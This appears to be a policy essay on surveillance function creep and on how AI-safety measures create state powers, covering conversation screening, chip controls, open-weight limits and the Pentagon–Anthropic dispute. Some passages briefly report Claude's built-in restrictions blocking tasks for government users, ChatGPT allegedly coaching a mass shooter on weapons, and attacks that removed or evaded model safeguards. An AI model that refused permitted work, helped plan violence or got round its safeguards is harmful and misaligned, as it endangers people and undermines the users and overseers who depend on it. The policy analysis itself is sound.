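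Much of what outsiders know about the flags comes from a phone app that officials used to collect data and receive instructions. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the app and published the results in 2019. Officers using it were instructed to investigate people who used too much electricity, often avoided the front door, rarely spoke to their neighbours, had relatives abroad or collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm". The app also flagged 51 online tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and software for evading censorship. An officer might have to visit someone just because a phone had gone offline or a car's driver was not its registered owner.

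AI played a smaller part than the platform's reputation suggests. Sania and colleagues find that simple rules, rather than machine-learning predictions, determined who was detained, although cameras with advanced software supplied some of the data. The campaign also relied on a large workforce. Xinjiang advertised around 100,000 security jobs in the year after Chen arrived, and the government sent more than a million officials to visit or stay with families, where the officials could report on how people prayed and what they ate.

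A leaked police bulletin obtained by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists shows what happened to people the platform flagged in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. The platform flagged 24,412 people. Police sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for the camps, and formally arrested or held another 706 as criminal suspects. Police therefore locked up about two thirds of the people flagged within days, which left little time for careful investigation.

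Few of the detainees appear to have had any connection with violence. Human Rights Watch studied a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, all flagged by the platform, and found that officials mentioned terrorism or extremism in only about a tenth of the cases. The others had done things such as studying the Quran without permission or using a file-sharing app. In another leaked list, from Karakax county, the most common reason for detention was having too many children.

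This function creep happened without officials abandoning their original purpose. China's government had long grouped terrorism with "separatism" and "religious extremism", and rules it introduced in Xinjiang in April 2017 counted "abnormal" beards and face veils as signs of extremism. Once the definition included ordinary religious habits, officials were using the system for finding extremists to control religious practice.

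### How many people China detained

Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many people the camps held, but the most common estimate is about one million. Adrian Zenz, a German researcher, reached it in 2018 from a leaked table of detainees in 68 counties and cities, which a Uyghur television station in Turkey had broadcast. He later raised his estimate to as many as 1.8 million. Chinese Human Rights Defenders, an advocacy group, also estimated about one million in 2018, based on interviews about only eight villages. In August 2018, a member of a United Nations committee cited estimates of a million or more, which made the figure widely known but added no new evidence.

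Hackers took police files from Xinjiang and passed them to Zenz, who calculated that just over 12 per cent of adults from ethnic minorities in Konasheher county were in some form of detention in 2018. Applying that rate to Xinjiang's roughly nine million Uyghur and Kazakh adults gives about 1.1 million detainees. That figure is probably too high, because the county is in the heavily Uyghur south, where detention was most intense. But the calculation makes an estimate of several hundred thousand or more hard to dismiss.

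China at first told the United Nations that no re-education centres existed. In October 2018 it wrote "vocational skills education and training centres" into regional law, and it has since described them as voluntary schools that taught Mandarin, law and job skills to people at risk of extremism. In December 2019 Xinjiang's governor said that all the trainees had graduated. A leaked manual from 2017 describes double-locked doors, video surveillance with no blind spots and strict measures to prevent escapes, which are hard to reconcile with the claim that attendance was voluntary.

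When many camps closed, some detainees were not freed but given long prison sentences. Official statistics show that Xinjiang's courts and prosecutors have dealt with more than 540,000 criminal defendants since 2017. In August 2022 a report by the United Nations human rights office concluded that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims may amount to crimes against humanity. China called the report false.

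### Does AI make repression work?

In Xinjiang, the government used AI along with police, camps and informers, so we can't tell from that case how much difference AI makes. Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tried to isolate its effect in *AI-tocracy* (2023), a study of facial recognition across China. They matched news reports of roughly 9,000 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020 with local governments' purchases of the technology, and found that police bought more of it after unrest in their area.

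The study also tested whether the purchases reduced later protests. Police buy cameras where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places would make the technology look ineffective. The study therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but doesn't depend on the police. Weather that usually brought more unrest had a smaller effect in places that had already bought more facial recognition. The companies that won these contracts also later developed more software, including products for ordinary businesses, so repression and innovation supported each other.

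This is good evidence that the technology helps local police deter some protests. But the study counted unrest from news reports. If officials who buy more cameras also get better at keeping protests out of the news, the estimate exaggerates the effect.

Anastasopoulos and Lian are more sceptical about what autocrats gain. Software that predicts disloyalty needs a threshold for calling someone a risk. A low threshold catches more real opponents than a high one, but also punishes many loyal or indifferent people and gives them a reason to be angry. Better computers can't remove this trade-off, because dissidents are rare, people learn to avoid whatever behaviour triggers an alert, and local officials manipulate the data to please their superiors.

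They describe China as swinging between the two errors. Officials rigidly enforced COVID-19 restrictions for nearly three years, then abruptly lifted most of them after protests broke out across the country in November 2022. In Iran, cameras that detected women without headscarves did not stop women from defying the law or millions of people from protesting in January 2026. The government survived by shooting protesters, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

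Their argument is convincing for a government that faces consequences for punishing innocent people. In Xinjiang, the government faced almost none. Officials detained large numbers of people for trivial reasons, and most of the victims belonged to a minority that could not threaten the government. False alarms may even have been useful to the officials, because people who can't tell what will get them detained avoid anything that might.

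The two studies are also more compatible than they first appear. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at recognising people whom the police already have on file, which is how it deters small protests. Moscow's Sfera, for example, began as a facial-recognition system for paying metro fares, but by 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Many Muscovites who had protested before say that police also detained them ahead of public holidays, before any new protest had begun. The police already had a list of faces, so they didn't need to predict who might become a dissident.

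Sfera is one of the six systems that Sania and colleagues compare. The others are the Xinjiang platform, Flock Safety's number-plate cameras in the United States, police facial-recognition vans in Britain, Amsterdam's software for detecting welfare fraud, and Lavender, which Israel's army used to identify targets in Gaza. The researchers followed each system from the first idea to its current use, and looked for features that weaken accountability or help officials to coerce people. They found that every kind of government had systems with such features, including shared databases, exemptions for the police and safeguards that users ignored. American police officers, for example, have to log a reason for searching Flock's data, but many have given reasons too vague for an auditor to check.

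They rightly conclude from this that the type of government doesn't fully explain the risk, but their evidence also shows that it matters a great deal. They looked for features that enable abuse and left those that might limit it for future research. A welfare applicant wrongly flagged in Amsterdam might face an investigation, whereas a wrongly flagged Uyghur could disappear for years. Amsterdam published the results of its pilot, while Xinjiang's authorities published nothing. Amsterdam was also the only government to formally dismantle its system, after audits showed bias against foreigners.

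### Secrecy, stored data and outside control

Historians and journalists study these cases because something went wrong, so the cases can't show how often surveillance spreads to new uses. They do give some idea of what makes the spread harder to notice and reverse.

| Case | Original purpose | Later use | How outsiders learned of it | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COINTELPRO | Disrupting the Communist Party | Disrupting civil rights and anti-war groups | Burglary, after 15 years | Exposure, then new laws |
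| Section 215 | Obtaining particular records for the FBI | Collecting nearly all call records | Leak, 7 years after the court's approval | An act of Congress |
| Section 702 | Spying on foreigners abroad | Searching for American protesters and donors | Declassified audits and court opinions | New rules in 2024, with disputed results |
| TraceTogether | Tracing infections | Criminal investigation | Question in parliament, after 9 months | A new law, then deletion |
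| Xinjiang | Preventing terrorism | Controlling religion and foreign contacts | Exiles, satellite images and leaks | No court or legislature |

Congress and the courts could have stopped both COINTELPRO and the bulk collection of phone records, and they acted once the public knew. But in each case, the public found out only because someone broke the law. The surveillance court already knew about the phone records collection and had repeatedly approved it after hearing only the government's side. Public knowledge doesn't protect people by itself. Much of the world has known about the repression in Xinjiang since 2018, but no Chinese court or legislature could use that knowledge against the Communist Party.

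When a government collects data on people before it suspects them of anything, it can easily put the data to new uses. COINTELPRO needed agents to follow, bug or deceive each target. Once a government has everyone's calls, contacts or faces on file, it can add a new group of targets by typing different search terms, and it can look back at what those people did before they became targets. Deleting the data removes this option even if the next government is worse than the present one, whereas that government could change a rule about who may search the data.

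## AI safety measures and the powers each creates

Measures against AI misuse differ greatly in how much they resemble the surveillance programmes that governments later used for other purposes. Some let a company examine what hundreds of millions of people write, while others only let an official see which building a computer chip is in. Each measure therefore needs to be assessed separately. Whether it creates dangerous powers depends on what it records, who keeps the records, how a government could get them, and whether it lets anyone deny other people access to AI.

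### Screening conversations

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company checks what people write to ChatGPT. Software scans messages and behaviour for signs that a user is breaking the rules. Trained staff then read the flagged conversations, along with earlier activity that seems relevant. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case to investigators. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

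This catches people who tell a chatbot what they are planning. In early 2026 a 25-year-old man in Florida told ChatGPT about a break-up and then threatened to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages. The police learned he had also been harassing the woman by phone. He pleaded guilty to three charges in August and received eight years' probation, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *USA Today*.

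Screening is much less effective against someone who hides the purpose of a question, spreads questions over several accounts or runs an open-weight model on their own computer. A trained terrorist is more likely to take these precautions than a jealous ex-boyfriend, so screening probably works worst against the people who could do the most damage.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not disclose how many led to charges or how many users it had screened. In one case that OpenAI cites as a success, a Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI told the FBI, and the FBI told Brazil, that he had discussed killing his eight-year-old son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that investigators received his messages without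 ChatGPT's replies. The Florida police file also left out the replies. Without them, investigators will find it harder to tell whether a user was planning a crime or writing fiction.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT the previous June without telling the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

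O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Software had flagged the account, but the staff who reviewed it found no "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI had since relaxed its criteria for reporting accounts, no longer requiring a user to mention a target, a method and a time, and would now report the same account. O'Leary also disclosed that the shooter had used a second account, which OpenAI found only after the shooter's name became public.

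*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm that sues AI companies, states that about a dozen employees had reviewed the activity and that some wanted to call the police. The surveillance had therefore detected the activity, but OpenAI's threshold for a referral was too high to include this case, and its ban did not keep the user out. A lower threshold might have prevented the attack, though nobody can know what the police would have done with the report.

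OpenAI has faced public pressure both for and against reporting users to the police. When the company disclosed in August 2025 that it might pass threatening conversations to the police, many users were furious (Al-Sibai, Futurism). Six months later, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canadians were angry that it hadn't done so, and British Columbia's government began planning legal action (Strickland, *B.C. Government Considering Legal Action Against OpenAI Following Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). In September, the province also asked the federal government to make AI companies accountable under criminal law (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

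Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34 in June. The bill would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and to have procedures for conversations about suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). British Columbia also wanted companies to be required to report violent content to the police, but the bill doesn't include this. The minister in charge prefers guidelines on what companies should report, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

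Pressure for something stricter has grown since then. After media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter, Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). Another report in November alleged that the chatbot had advised her on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories in the months before the attack (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*). If this is true, the model's refusals also failed, and improving them would not have required anyone to report a user.

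OpenAI has argued that frequent police referrals would cause harm, because officers arriving unannounced could distress a young person. Department of Justice Canada's legal review, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection from unreasonable search among the rights the bill could affect.

A legal duty to report threats would probably produce many more false reports. If courts can punish a company for missing a killer but not for sending police to an innocent person's home, the company will report whenever it is in doubt. American law already requires companies to report child sexual abuse material that they find. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times the company's rate for threats of violence. Most of that gap must reflect how common the material is and how easily software can recognise known images. Threats are much harder to recognise,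 so a duty to report them would cause more mistakes.

### A million false alarms

Suppose a chatbot has one billion users, 1,000 of whom are plotting a serious attack. Software that flags 99 per cent of the plotters and only 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag 990 plotters and about one million innocent people, so only about one flag in a thousand would be right. These numbers are invented, but any accurate-sounding test gives similar results when its targets are one in a million.

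A company can add more stages of review. In the table, each later stage keeps 90 per cent of the remaining plotters and clears 99 per cent of the remaining innocent people.

| Stage | Plotters still under suspicion | Innocent people still under suspicion | Share of suspicions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software scans every conversation | 990 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Staff read the flagged conversations | 891 | 10,000 | 1 in 12 |
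| Investigators look into suspects' lives offline | 802 | 100 | 9 in 10 |

Human review makes the alarms far more useful and is cheap. If each case took ten minutes, about 100 full-time employees could read a million cases in a year. The main drawback is the loss of privacy. Strangers would read the conversations of a million innocent people, many of whom had confided in the chatbot about their health or their marriages. The company would also have to store everyone's conversations long enough to review them in context. Investigators would then look into the lives of 10,000 innocent people, perhaps by questioning relatives or checking purchases.

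Review would work less well in practice than the table suggests, because the stages tend to make the same mistakes. A crime novelist whose questions the software flags may also alarm the reviewer. The software would also scan people continuously, and if its mistakes each month were independent of earlier ones, it would flag about 12 million innocent people in a year.

The company could make the software less sensitive. If it wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000 but caught only half of the plotters, it would flag 500 plotters and 10,000 innocent people. Far fewer people would lose their privacy, but the other 500 plotters would escape notice.

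Another way to improve the ratio is to look for more kinds of crime. If 100,000 people were planning some kind of violence and the software searched for all of them with its original accuracy, about one flag in eleven would be right. A system built to find terrorists would therefore waste less police time if it were also used for ordinary crime, which gives officials an honest reason for function creep.

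### What happens to the conversations

AI companies store users' conversations, and governments have to request them. OpenAI (2026) requires American authorities to produce a subpoena or similar order for account details and a warrant for the content of chats. It may release data without either when someone is in danger of death or serious injury. It will preserve data for 90 days at a government's request, and for another 90 if asked. It promises to tell users about a demand before it complies, unless the law forbids this or notice would be dangerous.

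Government requests to OpenAI for user data rose from 71 in the second half of 2024 to 309 in the second half of 2025 and 794 in the first half of 2026. Anthropic received 22 in the second half of 2025, not counting requests to preserve data. These numbers are tiny for services with so many users, and they don't suggest mass surveillance.

Referrals avoid some of these protections. When OpenAI decides on its own to report someone, the police receive private conversations without first asking a judge. In the United States, constitutional limits on searches apply to the government and mostly leave companies free to examine their own records. OpenAI's referral policy contains no promise to tell the user.

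The wider danger is function creep, because a new instruction is enough to change what the software looks for. If a government forced a company to flag people organising strikes, the scanning software, the reviewers and the channel to the police would already be in place. Records of earlier flags would also be available. Anthropic keeps conversations its systems flag as violations for up to two years, and the scores its software gave them for up to seven.

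Companies can reduce this danger by storing less. But in June 2026 Anthropic began keeping business customers' conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, even if the customer had paid for a service that stored nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives a reasonable justification. Some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work, and software that examines each message separately can't detect the pattern. Staff could read only flagged material, and a log they could not alter recorded each access.

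Anthropic abandoned the rule in less than three months. Banks, hospitals and law firms had found it hard to use the models, and Microsoft had restricted its own staff's use of them (Willing, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, 2026). The system Anthropic is introducing instead keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. OpenAI had announced a similar system two weeks earlier in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Its software looks for misuse across many interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrow warning signal, without the messages (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026).

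This is a clear exception to the ratchet effect, because a surveillance measure with a good rationale disappeared within a season when the people under surveillance could take their money elsewhere. But only businesses won this concession. Anthropic continued to store individual subscribers' conversations, as it always had. The new systems may also be weaker when the customer is the attacker. A bank would want to know whether a thief is using its account, but a criminal company would have no reason to help investigate itself.

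### Identity checks for powerful models

A company can also refuse to serve people until it knows who they are. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.1 only to organisations it has vetted, because of the model's abilities in cybersecurity and biology. Since April 2025, OpenAI has asked some developers for government ID before letting them use certain models. Such checks make it harder for a banned user to return with a new account, and might have helped OpenAI notice the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account. They don't stop a criminal who uses someone else's account, and Anthropic told customers that some of the misuse it had seen involved stolen business credentials.

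An identity check gives the company, or a contractor that checks documents for it, a list of names linked to accounts. Hackers can steal such lists. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that an attack on a contractor might have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users, who had submitted them to prove their age. A government that obtains the list can use it to find the conversations of a person it dislikes, which is difficult if users are anonymous. Many users have already given a phone number or a payment card, so the check often adds less information than it seems to.

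The power an identity check creates depends mainly on how many people have to pass it. Vetting a few thousand laboratories and security firms exposes few people's private lives, though it lets the AI company, or a government that pressures it, decide who may use the best tools. Checking everyone who wants to use a chatbot would stop people from asking anonymously about abortion, sexuality or an abusive husband. In *Mark Carney’s Plan to Check Ages of Social Media Users*, LeBrun (2026) reports that Canadian advocacy groups make a similar objection to age checks on social media, which they expect to harm vulnerable communities.

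### Know-your-customer rules for cloud computing

Someone who wants to train a model, or to run one without a company's safeguards, needs chips, and the easiest way to get them is to rent them from a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and record their names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. The government could inspect how providers ran these checks. Providers would also have to report foreigners who trained very large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office a year later without making the rule final.

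These records reveal far less than conversations do. A provider knows who rented how many chips and for how long, but doesn't need to know what they computed. A rule can also exempt almost everyone, as in Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's 2023 proposal to check only customers who rent enough computing power to build a frontier model. The Commerce Department's proposal was wider, because a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking them all.

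Know-your-customer rules with a high computing threshold protect privacy but miss most terrorists. The proposed reporting rule would have started at 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Training on that scale takes roughly 70 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, and costs about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. A terrorist who wants advice from an existing open-weight model can rent eight chips for about $16 an hour. Rules with a high threshold therefore help against a hostile state or rich company that trains a dangerous model, but do almost nothing against a small group that runs one.

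A government could misuse the rules by pressing providers to drop particular customers. This has arguably happened without such rules. Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks in December 2010, soon after a senator's staff contacted the company about it, although Amazon denied that this was the reason. Reliable customer records would make it harder for an unpopular organisation to return under another name.

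### Tracking chips and switching them off

Governments can also regulate the chips directly. The mildest way is to track their location. A trusted computer sends a chip a message, and the chip replies with a code that only it can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within ten milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,000 kilometres away. This can show that a chip sold to Malaysia has ended up somewhere else. It records only where data-centre equipment is, not how anyone uses it.

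In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, designed a way to check how people use AI chips. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would keep records of the training, which an inspector could later use to confirm that the declared training would produce that fingerprint. Governments would also track chip sales, so that nobody could collect thousands of unregistered chips. The design leaves consumer devices alone and keeps the developer's data and methods confidential. Shavit listed several technical problems that researchers still had to solve.

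Inspectors need to examine only a small share of a country's chips to catch a large operation. Suppose a country has one million AI chips and somebody secretly uses 10,000 of them to train a model. Inspectors who check 300 chips at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 10,000. If the secret project uses only ten chips, the chance is about 0.3 per cent. Random inspection is therefore good at detecting the training of frontier models but would miss almost anything a terrorist cell would do.

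Remote control goes further than inspection. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest chips that need a new digital permit every few weeks and slow down or stop without one. Whoever issues the permits could disable smuggled chips, but also the computers of a newspaper or a foreign hospital. In July 2025 the Chinese government summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches and that such devices would help hackers. Designers can reduce the danger by requiring several independent parties to approve any shutdown, but a government that controls all the parties can still approve one alone.

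### Are chips like uranium?

Supporters of strict chip control often compare it to uranium control, which most people accept. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* rejects the comparison. Its author, thedavidsj, had a leading role in advising the US government on export controls for AI chips.

In large quantities, uranium that can serve as fuel has only two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can follow the uranium to the power station without needing to know how anyone uses the electricity. AI chips are more like the electricity, because they have many legitimate uses. An authority that wanted to prevent only the dangerous uses would have to inspect all the others too. thedavidsj spent months looking for a technical way to identify the risky computations while keeping the rest private, and concluded that there was probably none.

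Whoever ran a strict system would control a resource that the whole economy needed and would have intrusive powers to enforce that control. The post warns that at a time when many democracies are weakening, such an authority could make authoritarian rule permanent, which could be worse than no future at all. People who favour slowing AI down therefore need to weigh this risk as well as the harm from delay. But thedavidsj considers some export controls and know-your-customer rules justifiable, and objects more strongly as controls become more severe.

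Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if anybody builds it soon, want much stricter controls. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), by Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and David Abecassis, describes the measures governments would need to jointly stop AI development, including tracking chips, concentrating them in monitored data centres and being able to shut them down. A draft treaty that MIRI published later that year would require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. This threshold would exempt a gaming computer but cover a university department with three standard AI servers.

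If MIRI is right about the danger of extinction without these controls, they could be worth even a serious risk of tyranny, since people can sometimes overthrow a tyrant but can't recover from extinction. The institute's researchers warn that unrestricted AI could also concentrate power, because the winner of an AI race might be able to rule everyone else. If several rival countries enforced a halt on one another, no single government would control all the chips.

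*Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* calls the MIRI paper an "unsettlingly authoritarian roadmap" and proposes voluntary standards, insurance and competing private certifiers instead. These measures might influence companies that care about their reputations, but terrorists have no such reputation to protect. The post also accepts that central control works faster in an acute crisis.

Verification researchers offer a more promising answer to the privacy objection. In 2025 James Petrie and colleagues proposed putting a second processor beside each AI chip, in a casing that shows or resists tampering. This processor would check locally whether the chip was obeying an agreed rule and report only the result to outsiders. The design would be public, so anyone could look for hidden functions. Such a device could plausibly confirm that a training run stayed below a certain size without revealing what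 the model was for.

But it could not easily tell a vaccine researcher's questions from a bioterrorist's, because the difference is the person's intent. Shavit's design and thedavidsj's objection are therefore largely compatible. Inspectors can probably enforce limits on very large training runs without entering most people's lives, because few organisations do them and the amount of computing is what matters. To stop small groups from using a finished model for harm, inspectors would have to examine the content of ordinary computing, and there the comparison with uranium fails. Even the limits on training will reach further as algorithms improve, because the authority will have to lower its threshold or give up.

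Private checking also leaves open who chooses the rule. A processor that confirms a limit on training could later enforce a ban on encryption if somebody with the right keys updated it. Petrie and colleagues would require several parties to agree to an update, which helps only while those parties remain independent.

### Limits on open-weight models

All of these measures are easier to avoid if powerful models are free to download. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 chat models using one graphics processor and less than $200 per model.

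A limit on open weights applies to the developer before release, since nobody can recall a model afterwards. A government might require tests for dangerous abilities and forbid developers to publish the weights of models that fail. This records nothing about users, so on a narrow view it isn't surveillance. It could keep the most dangerous abilities out of terrorists' hands for a while, but it does nothing about models that are already public. It also doesn't bind developers abroad, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released many strong open-weight models.

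Limits on open weights create power indirectly, by increasing the power that every other measure creates. If the law confines good models to a few services, a dissident who would have run one at home has to accept whatever screening and identity checks those services use. The limits are even more intrusive if a government tries to enforce them against people who already have copies, since it would have to search private computers.

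These limits do much less harm if they apply only to models proven to have a specific dangerous capability, such as expert skill in making viruses. Developers can also remove some dangerous material from the training data and still publish the model, so that users have a tool nobody monitors.

### How much power each measure creates

Two of the measures clearly create powers like those that governments have abused. Screening conversations lets a company, and potentially a state, see and search what huge numbers of people think. Remote control of chips lets someone disable other people's computing. Tracking the location of chips and checking very large cloud customers bear little resemblance to those powers, because they affect few people and reveal little about them. Identity checks and limits on open weights fall in between, and how closely they resemble those powers depends mostly on the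 details of each rule.

The table lists the measures from those that create the least power to those that create the most. The order is a judgement about typical designs. Screening, for example, would rank as safer if the company stored nothing and could not change its targets in secret. Remote control ranks as creating less power than inspection of all computing because it can punish an opponent whom the government has already identified but doesn't help to find one.

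| Measure | Power it creates | Reason for its place | Misuse it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking the location of AI chips | Knowing where data-centre equipment is | Reveals nothing about individuals or what they compute | Smuggling to hostile states |
| Know-your-customer rules for very large cloud customers | Knowing who rents enough chips to train a frontier model, and pressing providers to drop them | Affects few organisations and records no content | Secret training of dangerous models on rented chips |
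| Inspection of large training runs, as in Shavit's design | Enforcing limits on who may train what | Spares consumer devices, but the threshold may have to fall | Training of forbidden models |
| Identity checks for the most capable models | Choosing who gets the best tools, and linking accounts to names | Mild for a few vetted organisations, serious for the whole public | Casual misuse and the return of banned users |
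| Limits on open-weight models | Forbidding publication | Collects no data, but drives people to services that do | Use of new dangerous models without safeguards |
| Screening conversations and reporting users to the police | Searching the private thoughts of hundreds of millions of people | A new instruction is enough to change the target | Attacks by people who reveal their plans |
| Remote control of AI chips | Disabling the computing of a company, an opponent or a country | Acts on people directly, and they can't easily switch to other chips | Use of smuggled or stolen chips |
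| Inspection of everything that chips compute | Watching and stopping any use of AI | Combines the powers of screening and remote control and leaves no alternative | Most misuse, if inspectors could recognise it |

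## Security law applied to AI companies in the United States and China

In 2026 the US government barred one AI company from defence work, made it withdraw two models from customers worldwide, and persuaded another company to delay a public release. It did so without any law written for AI. China has had rules for generative AI since 2023, and they make political censorship part of the safety test.

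### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for them, for example by allowing offensive cyber operations, but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon told the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

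The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk under two procurement laws. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that the label more typically goes to companies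 suspected of ties to hostile governments.

The US government argued that an army can't depend on a supplier that might refuse a task in the middle of an operation. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the best version of this case, arguing that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but can't expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This is a good reason for the government to buy from another supplier, but it doesn't explain why a company that sells boots to the army should have to stop using Claude for its payroll.

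Two courts reached opposite conclusions. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. Officials first claimed that Anthropic had a back door into Claude after delivery, but later dropped the claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin also noted that Hegseth had threatened to commandeer Claude as essential to national security days before he called Anthropic a danger, and that the Pentagon kept negotiating for Claude afterwards.

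On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which Hegseth had made under a 2018 law on supply chain security. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, this law is rarely used, and the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the majority's finding that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, regardless of the company's views on regulation.

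Lin had examined one such refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. But the appeals judges were more willing to defer to the Pentagon. When they declined to suspend the designation in April, they weighed financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

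Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still pending in November. Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

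Nobody has shown that the Pentagon planned to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. But under "all lawful uses", the government initially decides what is lawful. Officials treated the bulk collection of phone records as lawful for years before the public heard of it. The contract was only a weak safeguard, though, because Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the two limits.

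### The order that took two models offline

The dispute with the Pentagon had little to do with criminals or terrorists, but the government's next steps were a response to fear of misuse. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and on 2 June Trump signed an executive order on such models.

Under the order, the NSA tests a model's hacking ability against classified benchmarks and decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". If so, the developer is expected to give the government access 30 days before anyone else outside the company. The government also helps choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. The apparent aim is to give officials time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can exploit them, which is a sensible precaution. The order describes the scheme as voluntary and says it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

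Ten days later the Commerce Department took a much harsher step. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic now needed an export licence to provide Mythos 5, or its more restricted public version, Fable 5, to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026)). Anthropic couldn't tell which of its customers were American, so it shut off both models for everyone (Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026)). On 26 June the department let a small set of approved organisations use Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned to the public on 30 June, after 18 days.

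The stated concern was national security, but Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way round the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive had told the treasury secretary. If the method gave anyone with an account the full hacking ability of Mythos, the government had reason to act within hours. But the technical details remain secret, and it is unclear whether anyone independent checked them. Amazon also has conflicting interests as a source, because it competes with Anthropic and is one of its biggest investors.

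Withdrawing one company's models may have gained little time. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better. But the newer Mythos 5 could have been further ahead of GPT-5.5, so the tests don't prove that the withdrawal order was pointless.

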